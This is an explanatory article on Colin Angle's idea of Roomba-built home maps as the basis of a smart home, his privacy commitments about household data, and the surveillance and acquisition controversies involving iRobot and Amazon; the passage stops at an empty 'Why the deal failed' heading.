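# Colin Angle on robots that understand the home: the spatial AI vision, its privacy promises and the surveillance objection

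## Why did Angle think a smart home needs a robot that maps it?

Colin Angle is an American roboticist who co-founded iRobot in 1990 with Rodney Brooks and Helen Greiner, colleagues from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab. The company built bomb-disposal robots for the US military, launched the Roomba robot vacuum in 2002, and sold its military business in 2016 to focus on the home. By 2020 it had sold more than 30 million home robots. Angle was chief executive from 1997 until January 2024, when a planned sale to Amazon collapsed. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its Chinese manufacturer, Shenzhen Picea Robotics, took it over. Angle's current company is Familiar Machines & Magic.

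In a smart home, the lights, heating, locks and appliances connect to a network so that software can control them. From about 2015 Angle argued that smart homes disappointed their owners because the software lacked information about the building it controlled. He called this missing information spatial understanding: where the rooms are, what is in each, and where the people are. A robot that already drove through every room to clean it could supply most of that information as a by-product.

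### The argument, and the kitchen lights

Angle explained his reasoning most fully in a 2017 Xconomy interview with Robert Buderi, *IRobot’s Colin Angle on the Home Run of Robotics (It’s Not A.I.)*. He began by complaining about the products then on sale, estimating that turning on a bulb with a phone took 20 seconds, while using a wall switch took half a second. In his view, a house worth paying for would act without a command, turning on the lights and adjusting the heating when someone walked in, then shutting the room down some time after they left. To do this, the system needs a record of what a room is. In *iRobot Founder and CEO Colin Angle*, an interview for the trade association behind the CES electronics show, Angle told Stevens (2018) that the devices in a home "don't know where anything is".

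Angle doubted that owners would enter all this information themselves. *When Will Your Smart Home Program Itself?*, his LinkedIn post from the pandemic years, gives the example of a video recorder that blinks 12:00 for years because setting the clock is such a nuisance. Without the right time, it can't make timed recordings, so it is much less useful. Setting up a smart home takes more work, because the devices come with separate apps that don't work together. Paying an installer is expensive. Angle told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that filling the house with cameras and writing custom software for it would work, but not for many households.

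The remaining option is to collect the information automatically. People buy a robot vacuum to clean the floor, but it also has sensors and has to go everywhere it can reach, so they get a map with no extra effort. Angle told Xconomy that Roombas were making millions of maps a week by late 2017.

Angle's standard example was the request "turn on the lights in the kitchen". A system that is going to obey has to get several things right in order:

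1. It must turn the sound into words. Amazon's Alexa and Google's Assistant could already do this.
2. It must connect the word "kitchen" with a particular area of this particular house. Households also have names of their own, and Angle's *Memo to the Smart Home* gives the example of a "muck room".
3. It must pick out the bulbs in that area. The same post cites a US Department of Energy figure of more than 45 bulbs in the average American home.
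4. It must be able to send the command to those bulbs, which another company probably made, through a link that the customer has approved.

Angle told Xconomy that Alexa in 2017 could not act on a request to turn on the kitchen lights because it had no information about what the kitchen was or which lights were in it. For the lights to come on without a request, the system must also detect that a person has entered the room.

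But people were already doing this by hand. Someone who installs a smart bulb can pick "kitchen" from a list in an app, and from then on the spoken command works without a floor plan. The kitchen lights therefore show that a map might save some set-up, not that a smart home needs one, and how much that is worth depends on whether one believes the video-recorder comparison. Angle's case is better for behaviour that depends on geometry. Fortune's *Roomba Vacuum Maker iRobot Has a New Strategy Turning Heads* (2017), the Reuters story that later set off a privacy dispute, includes examples from Guy Hoffman, a robotics professor at Cornell, such as speakers that match the acoustics of a room and lamps that adjust to the position of the windows and the time of day. Hoffman compared devices without maps to a tourist in New York who never leaves the subway.

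A second gap is that a ceiling lamp does not appear on a floor plan, so the robot needs another way to find it. Angle spoke as though this would follow once the map existed, but he did not explain to IEEE Spectrum or Xconomy how it would work.

### From a floor plan to a map with names

The Roomba 980, which iRobot (2015) launched that September at $899, made the argument plausible. Earlier Roombas moved more or less at random and turned when they hit something. The 980 had a camera and used simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a technique that universities had studied for decades and that usually needed a lot of computing power.

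SLAM deals with a circular problem, because a robot must know where it is to add a chair leg to its map, but it needs the map to work out where it is. So it does both together, using each to correct the other. According to CIO's *iRobot’s new Roomba 980 vacuum features room-mapping technology and Wi-Fi*, a low-resolution camera pointed at the horizon picked out distinctive patterns of light and dark, such as windows, table edges and the corners of walls, to use as landmarks. A sensor facing the floor measured how far the robot had travelled. Small errors in that distance add up, so the robot's estimate of its position would drift if it couldn't correct it when a known landmark came back into view. The robot also combined the camera with its proximity sensors so that it could still find its way if something blocked the lens. MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015)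 mentions a cat riding on top as a surprisingly common example of such a blockage.

The result was a two-dimensional map of where the robot had been, measured from its starting point. The 980 used it mainly to clean in parallel lines, return to its dock to recharge, and resume where it had stopped. The robot could not recognise objects or tell a kitchen from a bedroom, MIT Technology Review reported, and it deleted the map when it had finished. Leswing (2015), in *Roomba 980 robot smarter, yet still dumb enough to bash into walls*, spent a week with one in a small New York apartment and found that it bumped around much as its predecessors had and regularly got stuck on the legs of an Ikea chair. In the same article, Angle was already proposing to share the mapping data with a maker of connected light bulbs, with the user's permission.

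The bulbs would need a semantic map, a floor map that labels areas and objects with names a person would use. The names can come from the household or from the robot's guesses. The Roomba i7+, which iRobot (2018) announced three years after the 980, got them from the household. It stored up to ten floor plans with their room names, and its owner could tell it by voice to clean a particular room. Guessing was still at the research stage when Angle described it to IEEE Spectrum in 2017. Software that recognises a refrigerator and an oven can infer that they are probably in a kitchen, and a bed suggests a bedroom. Angle conceded that such guesses would never be right every time.

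Rooms were the top level of what Angle called a hierarchy of understanding, followed by large objects such as the refrigerator, and then the parts of objects that a machine can grip, such as the refrigerator door's handle. Each level makes a new kind of command possible. "Vacuum my kitchen" requires the room. "Go to the kitchen and get me a beer" requires the room, the refrigerator, the handle, some idea of what a beer looks like, and an arm. Angle also saw little commercial point in giving a robot an arm before it had a map, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Colin Angle* (2019) he asked why a robot that does not know where anything is should have an arm at all.

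Angle told IEEE Spectrum that what limits a smart home "isn't AI, it's context". In his account to Xconomy, AI had advanced faster than robotics by confining itself to the digital world, while roboticists were still trying to work out where the kitchen was. He is right that understanding language isn't enough, since a robot can parse a request for a beer perfectly and still not know which way to drive. But he separates AI from context too sharply, because recognising a refrigerator in a camera image is itself a job for AI. Angle told Fridman that processors capable of machine vision had become cheap enough for consumer robots only about two years before. Until then, robots lacked context partly because the AI they needed was too expensive to put in a vacuum cleaner.

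### The house as a robot

A robot that moves can do more with its sensors than a device on a wall. Why, Angle asked IEEE Spectrum, should a thermostat measure the temperature at one convenient spot in one room, when people care about the temperature where they sit? A robot carrying a thermometer could turn a single reading into a map of readings across the house. It could do the same for the loudness of the stereo, and could notice when something in the house was not working as it should. A camera gains as well, because a fixed webcam is usually pointing at the wrong thing and a robot can drive to whatever the owner wants to see. (Angle also thought a mobile camera better for privacy, since it can leave the room like a butler.)

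In a 2018 interview with The Verge, *iRobot CEO says the future of the smart home...*, Angle described the future home as an "inside-out robot". An ordinary robot has sensors, software that interprets them, and motors that act on the world. A house can have the same parts arranged around the people instead of inside a shell, with thermometers and cameras for sensing and heaters, blinds, lamps and windows for acting. Angle told Stevens that engineers already know how to design robots, so the smart home is not an intractable problem if they treat it as another robot. On this view, companies had worked in the wrong order, connecting everything and adding a voice interface without first asking what system the parts belonged to. The vacuum cleaner's role is to provide the rest of the system with the locations of things in the house.

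Such a system also has to track the people in the home. In November 2015 Angle suggested in Popular Science's *How iRobot Could Control Your Smart Home And Become Your Butler* that a platform built on the Roomba's map could follow family members by their phones, so that it could find your husband and have the home act accordingly. "When you map people's movements, you start extracting intent," Angle said. Somebody in the living room probably wants to watch television, so the house would turn the set on, offer their three favourite channels, and switch it off when they leave. This inference is weak, since people go into living rooms for all sorts of reasons and leave their phones on kitchen counters. The version Angle gave Xconomy by 2017 allowed for mistakes. The house would learn what usually happened when Colin sat down in the living room, start doing it unasked, and adjust when corrected.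 Both versions depend on a running record of who is where, which goes well beyond a floor plan.

Televisions that follow their owners about are a small benefit for so much machinery, but Angle had a larger goal. He told Xconomy that "the home run of robotics is not vacuuming" but helping people to stay in their homes as they grow older. He argued that there will not be enough young people to look after the old, so without machines that help, many people will lose their independence and their standard of living will fall. He expected several robots in each home, some to talk to and some to do physical work, such as carrying food to a person too frail to fetch it. His forecast of need is reasonable, but it does not show that a map of the rooms brings this help much nearer. Carrying a meal to someone in bed, like fetching the beer, is at the far end of the hierarchy.

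### From autonomy to partnership

For most of its history, iRobot aimed to build a machine that nobody had to think about. Around 2019 Angle changed his mind. In an article first published on LinkedIn, he called autonomy a "false promise" and asked for robots that take direction, work with people and other robots, and act as part of a larger system. In one of his examples, a parent with food all over the floor around a baby's high chair wants to tell the Roomba to clean there now instead of waiting for the scheduled clean. He also thought a Roomba should ask before driving through a puddle of unknown liquid, and perhaps offer to send iRobot's mopping robot, the Braava, instead.

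In August of that year, iRobot (2020) followed with iRobot Genius, a software platform for robots its customers already owned. Angle explained to VentureBeat how it handled a table. The robot drives around the table to see it from several angles, estimates its size, and draws a slightly larger zone to take in the crumbs. The app then tells the owner that tables often get dirty and asks whether to remember this one and name it. After that, the owner can ask for the table by name. Genius also suggested schedules, and areas to avoid where the robot kept getting stuck. Angle now counted a person switching the robot off as a failure of intelligence, worse than getting stuck, because it meant the robot had annoyed somebody.

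This is slightly at odds with the video recorder example. The argument for the mapping robot was that people won't configure their homes, yet Genius prompted users to name their furniture. The two are compatible if answering a question is much easier than starting from an empty menu, which seems right. But the home that "programs itself" had become one where the software suggested a program and the user had to approve it.

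Angle had wanted the Roomba to give information to the rest of the house, but Genius also let the Roomba use information from other devices and apps. A smart lock or the location-sharing app Life360 could signal that everyone had gone out and that it was a good time to vacuum. Angle told VentureBeat that an alarm switched off between 9:30 in the morning and three in the afternoon probably meant an empty home.

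### What was built

iRobot did build the part of the vision that concerned cleaning. By 2022 its Roomba j7 could identify more than 80 kinds of common object, from socks to pet waste, and could obey a request to clean around the coffee table, according to Tuohy, in *iRobot OS is the newest ‘brain’ for your Roomba* (2022). That is a working semantic map with objects on it, in a consumer product, seven years after a Roomba that could not tell one room from another.

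Sharing the robot's map with other devices was supposed to make the *home* smart, but it remained a plan for years. In October 2018 iRobot (2018) announced a collaboration with Google in which the Roomba's spatial awareness "may help to simplify smart home setup". At that stage Google received only the names people had given to areas of their homes, which owners had been typing in by hand all along, and nothing about the layout, the company told The Verge for *Google wants to improve your smart home with iRobot’s room maps* (2018). The following July iRobot's technology chief, Chris Jones, still described voice control of other devices through the robot's map as something to come (King, 2019, *With Alexa and an Innovation-First Approach, iRobot Is Building the Future*). In May 2022 Angle told Tuohy about a "home knowledge cloud", which an air purifier could use to determine that it was in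 the kitchen and could run noisily. He said other makers' devices would get the maps soon, perhaps through the shared smart-home standard Matter, once iRobot had settled the privacy and security questions. Amazon made its bid that August, and Stacey on IoT still described the home operating system as planned. There is no sign that other companies' devices were getting their locations from the Roomba by the time Angle left.

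In September 2017 Angle told IEEE Spectrum that robots able to fetch a beer would "definitely" arrive in five to ten years. He said the remaining work was "less invention and more engineering" to reach a price that households would pay. That range runs from September 2022 to September 2027, so at the end of 2026 about nine months remain. The forecast was about the industry, so another company could still fulfil it. iRobot did not do so under Angle, who hinted in 2022 at arms for its robots but left without having sold a home robot that had one.

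## What did Angle promise about data gathered inside the home?

Angle made most of his promises about household data between 2017 and 2019. On 24 July 2017, Reuters reported that iRobot might sell its maps to Amazon, Apple or Google, and the story, which Fortune also ran, caused a controversy. Angle replied four days later in a letter to the technology site ZDNet, and he repeated and extended the letter's promises in interviews over the next two years. He made six commitments in all, some much stricter than others.

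### The six commitments

The letter began with the best known of Angle's promises: "First things first, iRobot will never sell your data." MacRumors, which reprinted much of the letter, also published iRobot's explanation that Reuters had misinterpreted Angle and that the company had never discussed data deals with anyone. A reader commenting under the article noticed that iRobot was now promising not to sell data at all, whereas Reuters had reported Angle as saying that it would not sell data *without permission*.

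That rules out a sale even to a buyer the customer would have approved, but not giving maps away, perhaps to a speaker company that makes its products work better with Roombas in return. Shortly before the letter, in a statement that Trusted Reviews quoted, Angle said of the maps, "We do hope to extract value from the information", though only from customers who opted in.

The promise also has a gap if somebody buys the whole company. During the Amazon deal, Angle wrote on LinkedIn that iRobot "does not – and will not – sell customers' personal information", and that this would not change after the acquisition. But The Robot Report pointed out that Amazon would then own iRobot rather than be a third party, and probably would not have to pay for the data. Angle's wording had also changed from "your data" to "personal information", which may be a smaller category. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot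 Roombas*, a privacy guide for shoppers from the same period, credited iRobot with not selling data or sharing personal information for third-party advertising, but noted that it might share some app and website usage information for targeted advertising.

The second commitment was that the data belonged to the customer. "It's your data," Angle told The Verge in April 2018, and that July he told Stevens that "we treat your data as your property". On this principle, iRobot could not exploit a floor plan as its own asset, an idea the ZDNet letter had also rejected. "Property" is a loose word here, though, because people can usually take their property elsewhere, and Angle did not tell Stevens whether a customer could move a map to another company's robot. It is also unclear who owns the map when four people live in the house and one of them has the app. Angle was more careful on the Lex Fridman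 Podcast in 2019, saying that iRobot treated the data "as if it were the consumer's data".

Third, sharing needed permission. If customers wanted their robot to work with other connected devices, Angle wrote in the letter, "we will also require your permission". iRobot's Chris Jones confirmed in Digital Trends' *iRobot wants its Roombas to be the eyes and roving sensors* that users would have to opt in before a Nest thermostat or Hue bulbs received the map. Angle told The Verge that customers would need to give permission for uses "beyond helping your robot perform its job better", but iRobot decided what counted as helping the robot. He also promised to protect any data that iRobot shared, without explaining what a bulb maker could do with a map it received.

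Angle's fourth commitment, as he told IEEE Spectrum in September 2017, was that "none of the images ever leave the robot." Jones told Digital Trends that the robot processed its images on board and discarded them once it had worked out its position. The map left the robot only if the customer asked to see where the robot had been. iRobot then tidied up the map in the cloud and sent it to the customer's phone. Wi-Fi models also sent usage data to the cloud for the app's cleaning logs. In 2019 Angle told the podcast that images stayed on the robot and that "only semantic knowledge of the home" went to the company, with consent.

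If iRobot kept to this, nobody could browse photographs of a customer's living room on its servers. But the limit applies to the format of the information more than to its content. As recognition software improves, more of a picture's content can leave the house as labels, such as "cot" or "wheelchair". Angle expected the maps to become more detailed and told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that "we're at a very benign point right now". An owner at work couldn't use the roving webcam he recommended in the same interview unless images left the robot. He was also describing only the robots that iRobot sold. Its engineers had modified development robots that recorded images for them, and some of those images later leaked.

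Fifth, customers could have iRobot forget their data. Angle promised this to The Verge in 2018, and in 2019 he said it included single facts, such as which room was the kitchen. He had told IEEE Spectrum in 2017 that "we don't even remember your map unless you tell us we can". That was easy to promise while the Roomba 980 was deleting its maps anyway, and it mattered more once the i7+ began to keep them. Customers still have to ask for their data to be forgotten, and Angle did not tell The Verge what would happen to copies that other companies already had.

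Finally, Angle said on the podcast that iRobot had adopted GDPR "not just where GDPR is required". The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, in force since May 2018, gives people rights over the data companies hold about them, including the right to see it and, in many cases, have it deleted. Extending it to everyone was generous, but for American customers it was company policy rather than law, so iRobot could change it and they could not take a complaint to a European regulator. GDPR is also looser than Angle's own rule on permission in one respect, because it lets companies use some personal data without consent, for example when they need it to fulfil a contract.

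### A map in return for "clean the kitchen"

Angle said on the podcast that if customers let iRobot build a semantic map and know where their rooms were, they could tell the robot to clean the kitchen. "If you don't want the robot to do that, don't make the map," he said. Without the map, the robot would still do its best to clean the home, but nobody could send it to a particular room. He added that iRobot showed customers what it knew about their homes so that they could judge for themselves whether the exchange was worthwhile.

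For cleaning, this seems fair. A robot can't go to the kitchen without some record of where the kitchen is, so a user who refuses mapping would lose that function whatever iRobot's policy. It is less clear why the map has to leave the robot, which could in principle keep the room names in its own memory and take instructions from a phone in the same house. Angle's offer, as he described it, treated making the map and sending it to the company as a single choice.

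People also lose more by refusing as more of the house depends on the map. With a Roomba alone, someone who refuses gets a vacuum cleaner that is harder to direct. In the home Angle wanted to build, they would also lose the automatic lights and heating. Critics object that people who consent on these terms do so simply to get a working product.

### The butler who can leave the room

Angle also argued that a robot could make a smart home more private. In Popular Science in 2015, he contrasted his idea with a house like the Starship Enterprise, all-knowing and "always monitoring". He imagined a robot butler instead, and said that "if you want privacy, you can send the butler away". In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that people who wanted both a camera and privacy should put the camera on a robot, because it couldn't see them when it wasn't in the room.

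This is a decent argument about cameras. One moving camera sees less of the house at any moment than a camera in every room, and people can usually hear a vacuum cleaner coming. But a fixed camera pointed at the front door will never film the bedroom, whereas a robot vacuum has to go into the bedroom to clean it.

Sending the robot out of a room stops it from watching, but the robot keeps the map it has already stored. A real butler also remembers what he saw, and his employer has to rely on his discretion. For what the robot has already recorded, the household similarly depends on iRobot's promises about permission and deletion.

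The argument fails for the home Angle envisioned, which has to know where people are. His idea of following family members by their phones comes from the same Popular Science interview as the butler, and he told Stevens in 2018 that automatic lighting was "completely dependent" on knowing, among other things, "where the people are". If the robot is in its dock downstairs, something else has to detect that a person has walked into the study. That might be a phone or a motion sensor, which reveals far less than a camera, but it has to be on all the time. The owner can't send such a system away as they could a vacuum cleaner. This is close to the always-monitoring house that Angle said he did not want.

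### Why trust was "make or break"

Angle told the podcast that people's trust in iRobot with their data was "make or break" for the role the company wanted in the home. Customers who refused to share a map would be a bigger problem for iRobot than for a company that only sold vacuum cleaners, because iRobot wanted other makers' lamps and thermostats to rely on its maps, and every refusal would take a home off the platform. He told The Verge that iRobot wanted to be "a trusted aggregator of spatial information", passing its maps to other devices only with the customer's permission. He also thought that care for older people, his long-term market, would require a company with a long history of commitment to privacy, and he accepted that iRobot might miss some short-term opportunities as a result.

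This is a reason to take the promises seriously, since selling maps would have brought in some money but put the larger plan at risk. That reason applies only while the company expects to carry out the plan. A firm that is short of cash or about to be sold has different incentives.

Angle thought people judged robots more harshly than other devices. He told IEEE Spectrum that a Roomba collected, in many ways, much less information than a smart speaker, but that people feared a "robot spy" because it moved and they saw it as a creature. He may well have been right about the Roomba 980, with its bare floor plan, but a system that kept track of everyone in the house would compare much less favourably with a smart speaker.

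### Shoppers and the "grade A meat" standard

Angle told the podcast that advertising iRobot's privacy rules would backfire. After a privacy breach, he said, people get very upset, then go to the store and buy the cheapest thing without checking whether it meets any privacy standard. If he printed iRobot's commitments on the Roomba's box, he said, "I would sell less than I would if I did nothing at all".

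He gave no sales figures, so this is an executive's hunch, though a plausible one. Privacy promises on the box could make a shopper who had been thinking about carpets start thinking about cameras, with no easy way to tell whether the promises were reliable. His claim also seems to conflict with "make or break", because privacy can hardly decide a company's fate if its buyers ignore it. Both could be true if privacy matters to people only after the purchase. Somebody might ignore it in the shop and still refuse, a week later, when the app asks to share a map with other devices.

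Angle proposed a privacy standard that shoppers could recognise without studying it, which he compared to "grade A meat". Buyers would use the grade to choose between products, and companies that behaved well would gain sales. He said that earning trust was necessary but not enough, and that the industry had to talk about privacy in a way more people could understand.

### What device labels cover in 2026

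The nearest thing to Angle's idea in the United States is the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for internet-connected consumer products that the Biden administration announced in July 2023. The first version came close. According to The Verge's *The new White House Cyber Trust label for smart devices*, the proposed label would show how long a device would get updates, what kind of data it collected and whether the company shared that data.

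The rules left out the data items. The order by the FCC (2024), the US communications regulator, provides for a mark on the product and a QR code that links to more information. That information must include how to change the default password, whether security updates are automatic, and the date until which the manufacturer promises to fix serious vulnerabilities. None of the required information covers what the device records or who receives it. The FCC wanted to keep the first version simple, and asked the programme's lead administrator to consider whether privacy information, such as what a device's sensors collect, would be useful on the label. It cited a letter from Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues.

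Progress since then has been slow. The first lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025 amid an FCC review of its alleged ties to China. The FCC named the ioXt Alliance as its replacement in April 2026 (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). Commissioner Olivia Trusty took charge of the rollout in October (DiMolfetta, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*, 2026). According to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the FCC still has to settle the security controls, tests and public registry.

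The FCC is taking comments until 23 December on its latest proposals. Manufacturers would have to renew their certification every three years, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), and baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children might face more frequent checks. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) quotes the subjects on which the FCC wants comments. They include the label's design, renewals and complaints but not privacy, although privacy could come up under the label's design.

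The mark would give Angle part of what he asked for. It is simple enough to use in a shop, and he told Stevens that "privacy is meaningless if there is no data security". But it would not help a buyer find a company that kept promises like his, because a manufacturer could sell its customers' floor plans and still supply all the information the FCC requires.

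## Is a home-mapping platform surveillance even when users consent?

Angle spoke to Reuters in May 2017, according to Naked Security's *Privacy dust-up as Roomba maker mulls selling maps of users’ homes* (2017), but the story ran on 24 July. It quoted him on the services a home could offer given "a rich map of the home that the user has allowed to be shared". The trouble came from the reporter's paraphrase, printed in Fortune, that iRobot could reach a deal in the next couple of years to "sell its maps to one or more of the Big Three", meaning Amazon, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet. The same story said that iRobot would not sell data without its customers' permission, and that Angle expected most to give it to get the smart-home functions.

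### "Sell" or "share"?

Gizmodo wrote that the friendly robot vacuum was turning into a "creeping, creepy little spy". Ken Munro, a security researcher at Pen Test Partners, said in the BBC's *Robot vacuum company mulls selling maps of homes* (2017) that internet-connected products weren't growing as fast as manufacturers had expected, so "the temptation for gathering data from your house and monetising it is enormous". Jim Killock, director of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, said in Chief Executive's *Lessons from iRobot CEO Colin Angle’s Data Privacy Fiasco* that people think of a floor plan as private, but data protection law does not necessarily count it as personal data. He wanted companies to treat it as personal data anyway and to get explicit consent before collecting or sharing it.

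Angle first said that iRobot "has not formed any plans to sell the data", and then promised in the letter of 28 July never to sell it. Reuters had corrected its story by that day. The corrected version, which Gizmodo (2017) reproduced, said iRobot could reach a deal to "share its maps for free with customer consent". It added that the company would gain by connecting with as many other firms as possible, which would make the robot more useful.

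IEEE Spectrum more or less thought that Angle had been misreported, and wrote that iRobot had not intended the controversy and "(probably)" did not deserve it. The Verge changed "sell" to "share" in its article *Roombas have been busy mapping our homes*. But in *Roomba creator says it ‘will never sell your data’*, also in The Verge, Kastrenakes described the letter as a retreat and supposed that the backlash had forced iRobot to scrap whatever plans it had.

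Reuters would hardly have corrected the word if its notes clearly supported it, so "sell" was probably wrong. But having no plans to sell is an odd way to describe something the company had never considered, and Angle's first statement left a sale possible until the letter ruled it out. The correction also matters less to customers than to iRobot, because Amazon would have the map whether or not it paid for it.

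### Two meanings of "spy"

Angle and the critics were using different ideas of surveillance. That September, Angle described the fear to IEEE Spectrum as one of a company "stealthily gathering data and selling it to other people". If stealth is what makes data gathering surveillance, asking permission answers the objection. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, uses the word for a business model. In a comment that Mozilla Foundation quoted, Greer called Amazon "a surveillance company" because its profit and its power over markets come from what it knows about people. Under that definition, a customer's consent doesn't stop the data gathering from being surveillance.

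Whether Angle's platform would be surveillance in Greer's sense depends on how much a map reveals, what else companies can do with it, how meaningful users' consent is, and whether a new owner would keep the privacy promises.

### What a floor plan gives away

In 2017 CE Pro, a trade magazine for home technology installers, suggested that an empty room on a map might mean the owners are about to move, and that chairs grouped around a television might indicate how the household spends its evenings. The magazine also wondered about pets and house plants. Gizmodo wrote that the Roomba can identify the child's room because it bumps into the toys there. When Amazon offered to buy iRobot in August 2022, Ron Knox of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, set off a similar discussion on Twitter. People worried that Amazon could estimate income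 from the size of a house, or infer from a bare floor that somebody needed a sofa.

Angle answered in 2017 that the map showed little, and that anyone who looked at it would "know exactly what it is". Carpenter (2022), in *Amazon critics think the tech giant’s Roomba acquisition sucks*, went further and called the privacy argument "risible". Carpenter argued that Amazon could get the size and appraised value of a house from public property records, and would learn about a baby from the family's shopping before there were any toys on the floor.

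Carpenter is right about the size of the house, and the Roomba 980 could not have told a house plant from a stool. The reply is weaker for things that change from day to day. Property records don't show when a home is empty, which iRobot's later software tried to infer from locks and phones. Angle also couldn't rely for long on the map's lack of detail, because he was trying to add more. If the house could use a map to predict what its owners are likely to want, somebody else with the map could too. So this part of the objection was weak against the product on sale in 2017 but is strong against the platform Angle wanted to build.

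### New uses for old maps

Even Guy Hoffman, a Cornell roboticist who liked the idea, told Reuters that Amazon, Google and Apple could use the maps to recommend things for the home. According to MIT Technology Review's *Your Roomba Is Also Gathering Data about the Layout of Your Home* (2017), Amazon had the most to gain because it sells almost everything and could check its suggestions against a recent floor plan of the customer's home.

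iRobot replied to Gizmodo that it shared mapping data with nobody. If a customer linked a Roomba to Alexa, Amazon received only what it needed for voice commands, such as starting or stopping a clean. Gizmodo then asked whether iRobot would rule out ever sharing full maps with smart devices. "We cannot commit on policy details of hypothetical future use cases," a spokesperson said.

That answer was an honest admission of most of the point, because the business plan was to find new uses for the data. Consent given for a cleaning report in 2017 shouldn't cover an advertisement in 2027, but consent can cover new uses if the company asks again for each one.

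A reader of Naked Security raised a separate concern about thieves, pointing out that a breach would turn a database of well-off people's floor plains into "the ultimate burglary tool". iRobot's security practices were a good reply to this. Mozilla found that the company encrypted its data and stored information about robots separately from information about their owners, and outside testers whom Mozilla hired in 2022 found no problems with the Roomba i3. But these protections don't prevent uses of the data that the company itself approves.

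Users also don't opt in to having their data shared with the police. iRobot's 2017 policy, as Gizmodo summarised it, allowed the company to share data with the government on request. By November 2023, the wording Mozilla quoted was narrower in that it covered disclosures required by law, but it also let iRobot share information to protect people from harm, and iRobot would decide when that applied. A detective, an insurer or a divorce lawyer might be interested in a cleaning log, which could show when somebody pressed the button on the app, or in two saved maps, which could show that the furniture moved between Monday and Thursday.

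The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a phone's location history from the phone company. A record of who was in which room, which Angle's full vision would require, seems to deserve at least as much protection. The case for protecting a bare floor plan is weaker, because it reveals little about anyone's movements. In civil cases, one side can ask a court to make the other hand over records from an app. The most reliable protection is to keep the map on the robot, so that neither the police nor a litigant can get it from iRobot. Officers with a warrant could still seize the robot itself.

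### Permission in the speeches and in the settings

MIT Technology Review pointed out that iRobot could not defend collecting data as Facebook and Google can, by saying that users provide it in exchange for free services. Roomba's buyers had already paid, in some cases nearly $1,000, and thought they were getting "a deluxe piece of hardware". The app asks for a map when the customer already owns the robot and wants it to work.

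Angle's public language in July 2017 was opt-in. He said iRobot would "always ask your permission to even store map data", and would share it "only if you opt in". The app and its terms were looser:

- Cloud sharing was a setting that owners could turn off, which is opt-out.
- Customers had to accept the privacy policy before they could set up the app. CE Pro quoted its advice on stopping the collection of usage data, which was to disconnect the robot's Wi-Fi or Bluetooth from the app.
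- The policy required consent for sharing data with other companies for marketing. It did not require consent for sharing with subsidiaries, suppliers or the government, or in a sale of the company.

iRobot had replies to some of this. Customers who opted out could still use some advanced features, including voice control through Alexa, so refusal did not cripple the robot. Maps, too, were supposed to stay on the robot until a customer asked to see one. The speeches and the settings can be reconciled if tapping "agree" during set-up counts as permission, but that is a long way from the explicit consent Killock was asking for. The Verge recalled the chief executive of the email service Unroll.me, who had recently had to apologise for selling users' data to Uber and admitted that most people, himself included, don't read privacy policies thoroughly.

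Angle later shifted to describing data sharing as something customers could opt out of. On 30 August 2022 he wrote on LinkedIn that customers who didn't want their data shared with iRobot "can change their settings". *iRobot addresses privacy concerns amid pending Amazon deal* (Crowe, 2022) reprinted the post in full.

iRobot's own documents support this part of the objection well, at least for 2017. It was also the easiest part to fix. The app could have asked a plain question whenever a new feature needed the map, and applied the answer to that feature alone. That would still leave out the other people in the house, who may never see the app.

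### When the company changes hands

The 2017 policy let iRobot share personal information in a merger, a sale of assets, a change of control or a bankruptcy. When Gizmodo asked whether iRobot would amend this clause, the company twice replied that it was there "in the event a company ever purchased iRobot". This was poor reassurance, since a purchase was what a worried customer would have in mind. A purchase was also plausible, as the hedge fund manager Willem Mesdag had said in the original Reuters story that iRobot would make a great acquisition for one of the Big Three.

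iRobot would not promise Gizmodo that the words "never sell your data" would go into the policy. To its credit, it later put in something very close. By November 2023 the policy said "iRobot will never sell your information". But it still allowed sharing in a business transaction, and it said that companies with the same owner as iRobot could have access to customers' data under the policy's terms.

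### Amazon's offer

Amazon announced in August 2022 that it would buy iRobot for $1.7 billion. On 9 September, 26 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, to challenge the deal. They included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Color of Change and the Teamsters union. The full text of their request, Public Citizen's *Stop Amazon’s Purchase of iRobot*, combines two arguments that are easy to confuse.

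The competition argument relied on Ring, the video doorbell company that Amazon bought in 2018. By 2021, the organisations wrote, Ring was selling as many doorbells as its four closest competitors combined, helped by low prices and Amazon's own shop. They expected Amazon to do the same with Roombas, selling them at or near a loss through its Prime subscription to collect data its rivals could not get.

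On privacy, the organisations argued that Amazon would learn "extremely intimate facts about our most private spaces", and that after collection "there is no way to prevent" more intrusive uses. They feared that these uses would do the most harm to Black and brown communities and people seeking abortions. In the press release that accompanied the letter, Fight for the Future (2022) quoted Greer's accusation that Amazon already shared surveillance data with police without a warrant. The organisations overstated the case, because deleting the data or passing a law can prevent later uses. Their concern about combined data is more convincing, since a floor plan reveals little on its own, but Amazon could have combined it with data from a doorbell camera, a smart speaker and years of purchases.

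Senator Elizabeth Warren and five members of the House of Representatives sent the FTC their own letter on 29 September. Warren mainly objected that dominant companies should not be able to "buy their way out of competing", but *Warren, Jones, Lawmakers Call on FTC to Oppose Amazon’s Proposed $1.65 Billion* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022) also lists threats to consumer privacy. An Amazon spokesperson responded in *Warren, other lawmakers ask FTC to block Amazon deal* (Axios, 2022) that the letter contained "a number of falsehoods".

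Amazon had said that it did not use home maps for targeted advertising and had "no plans to do so". Angle may have been sincere when he said that iRobot's commitments would outlast the acquisition, but that decision would then be Amazon's. Amazon's statement described its current plans, which it could change without breaking its word.

### Why the deal failed

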